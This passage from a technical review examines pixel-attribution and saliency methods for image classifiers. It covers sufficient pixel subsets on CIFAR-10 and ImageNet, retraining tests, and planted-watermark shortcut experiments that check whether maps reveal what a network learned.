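Carter and colleagues report that the number of pixels a CIFAR-10 network needs can differ significantly between predicted classes, and they plot the subset sizes for all three architectures. On ImageNet, at a threshold of 90%, the mean subset for Inception v3 covered 40.0% of the image for English foxhounds and 28.4% for bee-eaters, but only 1.1% for bearskins (tall fur hats) and 1.3% for bath towels.

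Subset size depends partly on confidence, so a small subset doesn't necessarily mean that the network recognises the class by some trivial cue. If a network's logit for "ship" tends to exceed the others by a wide margin, ship images can lose more pixels before confidence drops to 99%, even if the network uses equally sensible evidence for ships and frogs. The average subset size for a class therefore can't show what the network has learned about it.

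Location is an even less reliable guide. Carter and colleagues counted how often each of the 1,024 positions appeared in the 5% subsets. For ResNet-20, the count was highest along the bottom border. They suspected that this came from ties between pixels, not from the foreground of the photographs. At many steps, masking any of several pixels leaves exactly the same confidence, for instance when it is so close to 1 that rounding removes the differences. A program that breaks ties by masking the first pixel in reading order will clear the top of the picture first and leave the bottom.

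They tested this by adding random numbers with a variance of $10^{-12}$ to the outputs to break the ties. On 1,000 test photographs, with three repeats each, the pixels moved from the bottom border towards the centre.

Changing the search method also changed where the selected pixels were. When Carter and colleagues ran the gradient version on CIFAR-10, masking one pixel per step, the subsets were concentrated near the edges of the image, even though the networks and photographs were the same. They reply that both versions find valid subsets, which is true, since the network is confident about either kind. But if central pixels and edge pixels are both sufficient, neither map can show which ones the network normally depends on.

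This also weakens the study's conclusion that Inception v3 relies too heavily on backgrounds in ImageNet, which was based on pixel subsets that lay mostly along the borders. Only the gradient version of the search was fast enough for ImageNet, and it favoured the edges on CIFAR-10 as well, so some of the border pattern may come from the search. The ImageNet result does show that border pixels can be enough for a confident prediction.

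### Patterns in the data, or the network's own answer?

The main argument that the dots are real patterns in CIFAR-10 is that a second network learned the task from them, which it could not have done if they were a quirk of one overconfident network. A new ResNet-18 trained only on 5% pixel subsets classified the 5% pixel subsets of test photographs with 94.97% accuracy.

As a sensible precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the class that the first network predicted, not for the correct label, so the selection could not reveal the right answer when the first network was wrong. But it could still reveal the first network's prediction, which is right about 95% of the time. A new network that learned to recover that prediction would also score about 95%. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, not a finding of the study.

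A toy classifier shows how five per cent of the pixels could produce a confident prediction. Suppose each of 1,024 pixels is +1 or −1. The classifier multiplies every pixel by a fixed weight, also +1 or −1, and adds up the products. A positive total means airplane and a negative one means ship. In one picture, 520 pixels count towards airplane and 504 towards ship, so the total is 16.

Carter and colleagues showed in 2018 that, for a linear score like this one, backward selection keeps the pixels with the largest products. The last 51 pixels therefore all count towards airplane, and the total rises from 16 to 51. The classifier is more confident than it was about the whole picture, just as the CIFAR-10 networks were.

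A second classifier with unrelated weights cannot identify the class from the same 51 pixels, because about half of them count towards ship under its weights. This resembles the poor transfer between the two ResNet-18s. But a new classifier can easily learn the task if it is trained on these subsets. Each visible pixel equals the first classifier's weight at that position in every airplane subset, and the opposite of that weight in every ship subset. After enough examples, the new classifier has learned the first one's weights and gives the same answers. It can then identify the class from a single visible pixel, although that pixel was very weak evidence in the complete picture.

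The leaked information is in the combination of the kept pixels' positions and colours. If the pixel values are random, the positions alone carry no information about the class, because each position is as likely to be kept for one class as for the other. Training a network on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did for other maps, could therefore miss this kind of leak.

Further retraining results support this explanation. Carter and colleagues also trained each architecture on subsets that a different architecture had selected:

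| Network that selected the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet-20 | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.48% | 92.50% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.76% | 94.88% | 94.97% | 94.88% |
| VGG-16 | 93.27% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.56% |

The accuracy depends far more on which network selected the pixels than on which one learned from them. A ResNet-20 usually reaches about 92% on complete photographs, but 94.88% when given only 51 pixels chosen by a ResNet-18. The chosen pixels probably encode the more accurate ResNet-18's prediction, since masking 95% of a photograph is unlikely to make the object easier to recognise.

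The same thing happened on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur and other damage. ResNet-20 scored 69.99% on the complete damaged photographs and 75.14% on ResNet-18's subsets of them, almost the same as ResNet-18's own 75.28%. ResNet-18 had processed each complete damaged photograph to choose the pixels, so ResNet-20's accuracy on the subsets doesn't suggest that it had learned something robust, as good accuracy on damaged photographs normally would.

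On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 trained on selected 10% pixel subsets put the correct class first for 71.37% of photographs, against 64.53% for one trained on random subsets. But the correct class was among its top five less often, at 83.73% against 85.36%. This is a small clue that the pixels were chosen to support a single answer, which would be expected to remove evidence about the alternatives. The pattern was weaker for ResNet-50, where the selected pixels led by 10 points on the first answer and 1.4 points in the top five.

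Jethani and colleagues proved a result about maps made for the predicted label that allows for such an effect, but they did not study sufficient input subsets on CIFAR-10.

But networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels reached 50% to 54% accuracy, about five times that of guessing, even though nobody chose those pixels to support an answer. Scattered pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs clearly carry a lot of information about the class. Backward selection also has no training of its own, unlike the selector networks that Jethani and colleagues found could learn to encode a prediction. It keeps a subset of the image's pixels in their original colours.

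The two explanations may also overlap. The first network learned from the training photographs, so each dot that raises its score for a class may reflect a real but very weak pattern, such as blue being slightly more common at some position in airplane photographs. The network could be accurate because it adds up a thousand of these weak clues. Backward selection then removes the clues that point to other classes, which makes the remaining ones look like strong evidence. On that account the signals are valid, as Carter and colleagues say, but the 95% accuracy greatly exaggerates how much 51 pixels reveal about the object.

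Carter and colleagues also tested the networks on full photographs. After training on selected pixel subsets, ResNet-20 and ResNet-18 both scored only about 21%, compared with 39% and 26% after training on random subsets. VGG-16 did better with selected subsets (42%) than with random ones (26%). These scores are difficult to interpret because, as they point out, full photographs are very different from the sparse images the networks were trained on.

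### A subset for any label

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, tested whether a subset of pixels has to give the same prediction as the full image. They took four random ImageNet photographs and five random labels, including gibbon, black widow and shovel. They then used the gradient search to look for pixels in each photograph that would make a vision transformer predict each label. For all 20 combinations, they found a subset for which the model predicted the chosen label with more than 90% confidence.

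The toy classifier behaves the same way. Its airplane picture contains 504 pixels that count towards ship. Keeping only 51 of them gives a total of −51, so the classifier predicts "ship" more confidently than it predicted "airplane" for the original picture.

Chefer and colleagues conclude that a sufficient subset does not necessarily show which pixels the network used for its decision, and they compare the search to an adversarial attack. Carter and colleagues had rejected that comparison because their method leaves the visible pixels unmodified, whereas an adversarial attack adds information to an image. That difference is real, but masking also changes the image, and a search that can choose which of 1,024 pixels to replace with the mean has many ways to influence the network's prediction.

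Twenty examples from one transformer do not show that every CIFAR-10 photograph has a subset for every class, but they suggest an experiment that could separate the two explanations for the retraining results. A researcher could assign each photograph a random class, select 51 pixels that make the first network predict that class, and train a new network to predict it from those pixels. High accuracy on test subsets could come only from the selection, because the assigned class would be unrelated to the object in the photograph.

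### Adversarial training, ensembles and input dropout

Adversarial training gives cleaner gradient maps, as the previous section described, but it doesn't rule out overinterpretation. Carter and colleagues tested a wide ResNet trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps per colour value. It still made predictions with at least 99% confidence from tiny subsets of pixels that look like nonsense. The evidence consists of example images, which don't show whether these subsets are larger or more meaningful than those of ordinary networks.

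Carter and colleagues also averaged the logits of five ResNet-18s, which raised accuracy from 95.28% to 96.15% and made the sufficient subsets larger than those of any single member, an improvement by the study's own measure. Ensembles of the other architectures, and one of all 15 networks, gave similar results. They attribute the larger subsets to the poor transfer between networks. Pixels that make one member confident have little effect on the others, so the average reaches 99% confidence only when the subset contains evidence for several members at once.

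Carter and colleagues assume that a larger subset means less overinterpretation, because people classified larger subsets more accurately. But the human test compared 5%, 30% and 50% of the pixels, and small differences below 5% may not affect how accurately people classify an image. Temperature scaling also enlarged the subsets, although it doesn't change the network's predictions or internal features. An ensemble may need more pixels partly for the same reason, because averaging logits from members that disagree lowers its confidence.

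A better argument that subset size matters comes from the networks' mistakes. At each confidence threshold tested, correctly classified test photographs had larger pixel subsets on average than misclassified ones. Confidence can't easily explain this, because the networks were less confident about their mistakes, and lower confidence would normally mean that more pixels were needed. A small subset may therefore be a sign that a prediction is wrong, though it doesn't show why.

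The other remedy is input dropout, which masks random pixels during training so that the network cannot depend on just a few particular ones. Carter and colleagues report that it partly reduces overinterpretation. It also makes masked images more familiar to the network, which removes one objection to testing the network with them. Their supplementary results show that accuracy rose on CIFAR-10-C but fell on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs collected in a similar way to the original. On CIFAR-10.1, VGG-16 fell from 86.23% to 81.00% and ResNet-18 from 88.89% to 86.28%.

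A later method, *AIM* (2025), trains a convolutional network to mask parts of its own feature maps before it classifies an image, using no annotations beyond the class labels. *AIM* conjectures that a network forced to choose a few regions will choose dependable ones. The toy classifier gives reason for caution, because the chosen regions can support the right answer without showing much of the object. SEAMS, the mask search described earlier, uses random crops and rotations, which should rule out scattered dots that work only at exact positions, but this has yet to be tested on CIFAR-10.

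## Planted watermarks: does the map change when the model learns a shortcut?

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relies on to classify an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph, which makes a map hard to check. A researcher can get around this by planting a cue. Suppose someone stamps a small logo on most of the training photographs of ships. If the trained network then classifies a frog photograph with the logo as a ship, it relies on the logo, and the map for that photograph should highlight the logo.

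The method might highlight anything conspicuous, as an edge detector does, so a bright logo in the map isn't enough to show that the network relies on it. The test needs a second network, trained on images where the logo appears equally often in every class and so doesn't help predict the class. If both networks' maps highlight the logo equally, the maps can't show which network learned the shortcut.

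### The horse photographs

The best-known shortcut found with a map is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The classifier had to tell horses from cars, and an LRP map highlighted a photographer's source tag that was more common on the horse photographs.

The network may well have used the tag, but the map alone can't show whether LRP marked the tag because the network used it or would have marked any pale lettering.

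### Three training sets

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels. They laid a pale, translucent logo with some text over the upper part of certain photographs. Its lines and letters cover about 12% of the pixels. They made three training sets:

- In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark.
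- In the balanced set, half of the dogs and half of the cats have it.
- In the third set, no photograph has it.

Clark and colleagues trained 25 small convolutional networks on each kind of set and measured each network's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random dog photograph a higher dog score than a random cat photograph. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Training set | Confounded test set | Balanced test set | Test set without watermarks |
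|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The AUROC of the confounded networks fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class, so the networks had used the watermark. They had also learned something about the animals, because a classifier that used only the watermark would score 0.80 on the confounded test set and 0.5 on the balanced one.

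To see whether the maps reflected this, Clark and colleagues calculated the relative importance of the watermark (RIW). If $a_i$ is the average absolute score of pixel $i$ over the three colours, $W$ the set of watermark pixels and $D$ the number of pixels in the image, then

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels score twice as high as the average pixel. Clark and colleagues computed it for every test photograph with and without the watermark. These are the means for cats with two of the five methods:

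| Training set | Integrated Gradients, watermark present | Integrated Gradients, absent | LRP-αβ, present | LRP-αβ, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.89 | 1.11 | 2.11 | 1.01 |
| Balanced | 1.72 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 0.99 |
| No watermark | 2.44 | 1.17 | 3.18 | 1.13 |

An edge detector scored 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it.

Across all three training sets, the presence of the watermark in the test photograph explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether a network was trained on the confounded or the balanced set explained only 2% to 3%. Including the networks trained without watermarks raises the share explained by the training set to between 8% and 31%, but those networks' maps marked the watermark most strongly. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous a feature is, and only slightly what the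 network learned about it.

The 3% figure understates the effect of training because it is a share of all the variation, most of which comes from adding a watermark to half of the test images. With Integrated Gradients, the watermark raised a cat photograph's RIW by 0.78 for the confounded networks and 0.69 for the balanced ones. With LRP-αβ, it raised RIW by 1.10 and 0.79, a noticeable difference. But someone checking a single network has no balanced one to compare it with, so an RIW of 1.77 for a harmless watermark would look like evidence of a shortcut.

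### Changing the numbers but not the picture

Clark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the colour values reversed, so that 1 meant darkest and 0 meant brightest. The pictures stayed the same, and the new networks were about as accurate as the old ones. But the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it when measured with LRP-ε or Gradient SHAP, a randomised relative of Integrated Gradients. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks.

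A likely cause is that these methods multiply by the pixel's value. Suppose a watermark pixel has brightness 0.9, a fur pixel has brightness 0.4, and the gradient is 0.2 at both. Gradient times input gives 0.18 for the watermark and 0.08 for the fur. After the reversal, the brightness values are 0.1 and 0.6, and a network that responds to the picture in the same way has a gradient of −0.2 at both. The absolute scores become 0.02 and 0.12, so the fur now looks more important.

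The other two methods, LRP-αβ and Deconvolution (the deconvnet described earlier), still gave the watermark extra importance. Clark and colleagues suggest that both respond more to edges than to brightness.

A second study replaced the watermark with overall lightness. It used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles from MS-COCO, encoded as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the confounded set, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on this set relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data.

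Darkness was as informative as brightness in this set, so a map that reflected the shortcut should give lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened photographs. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened photographs and less in darkened ones, whichever set the network had trained on. Only deconvolution gave lightness more importance in both, and it did so only for the confounded networks, as it should. The result is odd for a method with such a poor record on other tests, but it shows that a map can respond to this kind of shortcut.

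### Informative to the class or used by the network

Clark and colleagues ask whether a map marks features that carry information about the class. This differs from faithfulness, because a network can use a feature that carries no such information. Suppose one input is the signal plus the brightness of a watermark, and a second input is the watermark's brightness alone. The best classifier subtracts the second input from the first to recover the signal, even though the second input by itself carries no information about the class. Statisticians call a feature like the second input a suppressor.

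A balanced network might use the watermark to correct for the pale lettering over a dog's ear. A map that highlighted the watermark would then be faithful, but it would not be evidence of a shortcut. Clark and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the maps of networks trained without watermarks highlighted the watermark even more.

The watermark still affected those networks. Their AUROC fell from 0.898 on clean photographs to 0.871 when half of each class had the watermark, and to 0.847 when most of the marked photographs were dogs. The unfamiliar lettering apparently pushed their scores towards "cat", so a faithful map should give it some importance.

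AUROC measures only how a network ranks the photographs, so it can't show how much importance a map should give the watermark. The change in the logit when the watermark is removed would be a better guide, and the experiment already had every test photograph with and without the watermark. If the logit changed much more in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones, the maps would be clearly unfaithful, because they are similar for both groups.

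### Signs and missing methods

The study also leaves open what signed class maps would show. Clark and colleagues took absolute values and did not aim the measure at a particular class, which discards the most useful clue. In a confounded network, the watermark should raise the dog logit consistently. In a balanced one, its pixels could have effects in both directions. Here is an invented example with four watermark pixels:

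| Network | Scores for "dog" | Sum of absolute values | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Balanced | 0.3, −0.2, −0.3, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

The signed sum would distinguish these networks, but RIW would not. There is some reason to expect this difference in practice, since randomising a network's weights scrambled the signs of Integrated Gradients maps but left the outlines visible.

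The choice of methods matters too, because four of the five that Clark and colleagues tested have a known reason to mark whatever is conspicuous. Three multiply by the pixel's value. The fourth, Deconvolution, behaves much like Guided Backpropagation in networks with max pooling, which theirs have, and so tends to copy the image. They did not test the plain input gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, occlusion, RISE or LIME. All their networks had much the same simple architecture, and they ran the methods with default settings.

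### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Two earlier studies fill some of these gaps. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) placed every bird in a training set against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the shortcut.

They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with a map of the background alone, with the animal's area blanked out. The similarity (SSIM) ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and they took this as evidence that the maps identified the shortcut. When they instead used an ideal mask that marked the whole background evenly, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. All these scores come from the network that used the backgrounds. Another network's maps might also have marked the bamboo forest,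 because it is full of edges.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added that comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images from other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the planted class. They classified a network as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue.

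The table gives the similarity between maps of tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag. The X-ray networks estimated a child's age group from the bones of the hand.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
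| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps for the X-rays changed noticeably depending on what the network had learned, but those for the dog photographs hardly changed. For the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps resembled the tag-only map more than the gradient maps of the network that used the tag did. This supports Clark and colleagues' findings, using three methods they did not test. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

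SSIM is a weak measure here because shared blank areas raise the score, and an ideal tag map is mostly blank. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested SSIM on artificial maps of simple shapes. Perfect maps scored 1.000 and maps of pure noise scored 0.965.

### Would a person notice?

Both studies by Adebayo and colleagues also tested people. In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with predictions and maps, then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the classifier. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both networks. Most participants noticed that the faulty network's maps marked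 unexpected places, but some still recommended it.

The 2022 study had 200 participants and told only some of them that the network might rely on an irrelevant cue. These are the median ratings of a network that did:

| Shown with the predictions | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

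SmoothGrad maps made people less willing to recommend the faulty network, but not enough to reject it. The normal network got a median rating of 4 with SmoothGrad maps, with or without the warning, so the maps helped people tell the two networks apart by only one point. People rejected the faulty network only when they had both a warning and TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

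The maps may contain more information than people can see. Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks with a planted cue and 100 without it, then trained another classifier to tell which kind of network a single Integrated Gradients map came from. On maps from networks not used in its training, it was 72% to 83% accurate for flat drawings of shapes (dSprites) and at least 98.7% accurate for rendered 3D shapes. It succeeded on the 3D shapes even when the image had no cue and came from an unaffected class, where people could see nothing unusual. But it was trained on maps from many networks known to rely on that same cue, which someone looking for an unknown shortcut would not have.

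Newer methods combine the maps of many images so that nobody has to spot the cue in one of them:

- *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the scores within meaningful segments, such as "sky" or "wheel", and found planted shortcuts that affected only a small share of an ImageNet-based dataset.
- *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and compares the rankings of three networks. This could help with Clark and colleagues' objection, because a conspicuous block that ranks high for every network would not stand out.
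- *Hide and Seek* (2026) scores concepts instead of pixels. Its scores tracked networks' growing reliance on a planted colour block, with correlations of 0.85 on photographs of faces (CelebA) and 0.82 on everyday scenes (COCO-Stuff).

Some researchers also use planted cues to rank attribution methods, as in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024). Clark and colleagues warn that a conspicuous cue can make methods that mark anything conspicuous look more accurate than they are, and recommend cues that blend into the image.

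### When the cue is missing

A shortcut can also cause mistakes on photographs that lack the cue. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) trained a network on photographs in which every cat had a watermark and no dog did. The network then misclassified most cats without a watermark as dogs. Its gradient maps usually highlighted the empty corner where the watermark would have been, though less clearly than when the watermark was there. When only half of the training cats had a watermark, very few maps of misclassified cats highlighted that corner.

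The same demonstration includes a network that classified animals by their colour. Its maps marked the face and body, which would reassure most viewers.

Results conflict on whether Grad-CAM marks the place where a missing cue would be. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) planted a red square in the corner of sheep photographs and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. When the network misclassified a sheep without the square as a cow, the Grad-CAM map marked mainly the sheep. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that had learned to rely on a 5-by-5 marker in the top-left corner. In 92% of images without the marker, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell where the marker would have been, compared with 56% for a gradient map. Whether Grad-CAM shows a missing cue therefore seems to depend on the network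 and the task.

### Planted cues on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 networks can learn a planted cue from very few examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern to a few training photographs of one class, such as airplane. They then added the same pattern to test photographs and counted how many had their predicted probability for that class rise by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise, marking three of the 50,000 training photographs was enough to increase this count significantly. Someone checking a few hundred training images would probably miss all three. The paper's pixel-importance plots show the first-layer weights of a network trained on MNIST, which grew in the marked corner as the number of marked digits rose.

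Bacha and George made pixel-importance maps in an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a planted cue. They used only dogs, ships and automobiles, and put a coloured square in the lower-right corner of some of the training dogs. They trained a small network for each of 17 proportions of marked dogs, from 0% to 100%. As the proportion rose, the networks misclassified more of the test ships with an added square, which confirms that the networks learned to use the square as a shortcut.

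Their maps show the pixels of training photographs, not of the photograph being classified. The method first measures how similarly a training photograph and a test photograph would change the network's weights $\theta$:

$$S = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}},\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the loss on each photograph. If $S$ is negative, a training step on the first photograph tends to make the network worse on the second. The map is the gradient of $S$ with respect to the training photograph's pixels. For marked ships, Bacha and George mapped the ten most harmful training photographs and found that the top 10% of pixels fell increasingly within the square as more dogs had it.

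Part of that rise may occur simply because the ten photographs are more likely to include the square when more of the training dogs have it. The experiment also has no network trained with the square equally common in all three classes, so a method that marked any bright square could give a similar result.

Adding that comparison on CIFAR-10 would take little compute. The 75 networks in Clark and colleagues' design would train in about four minutes at the speed Jordan reported for 94% accuracy. A researcher could keep the signed map for each class and record how much each logit changes when the watermark is removed.
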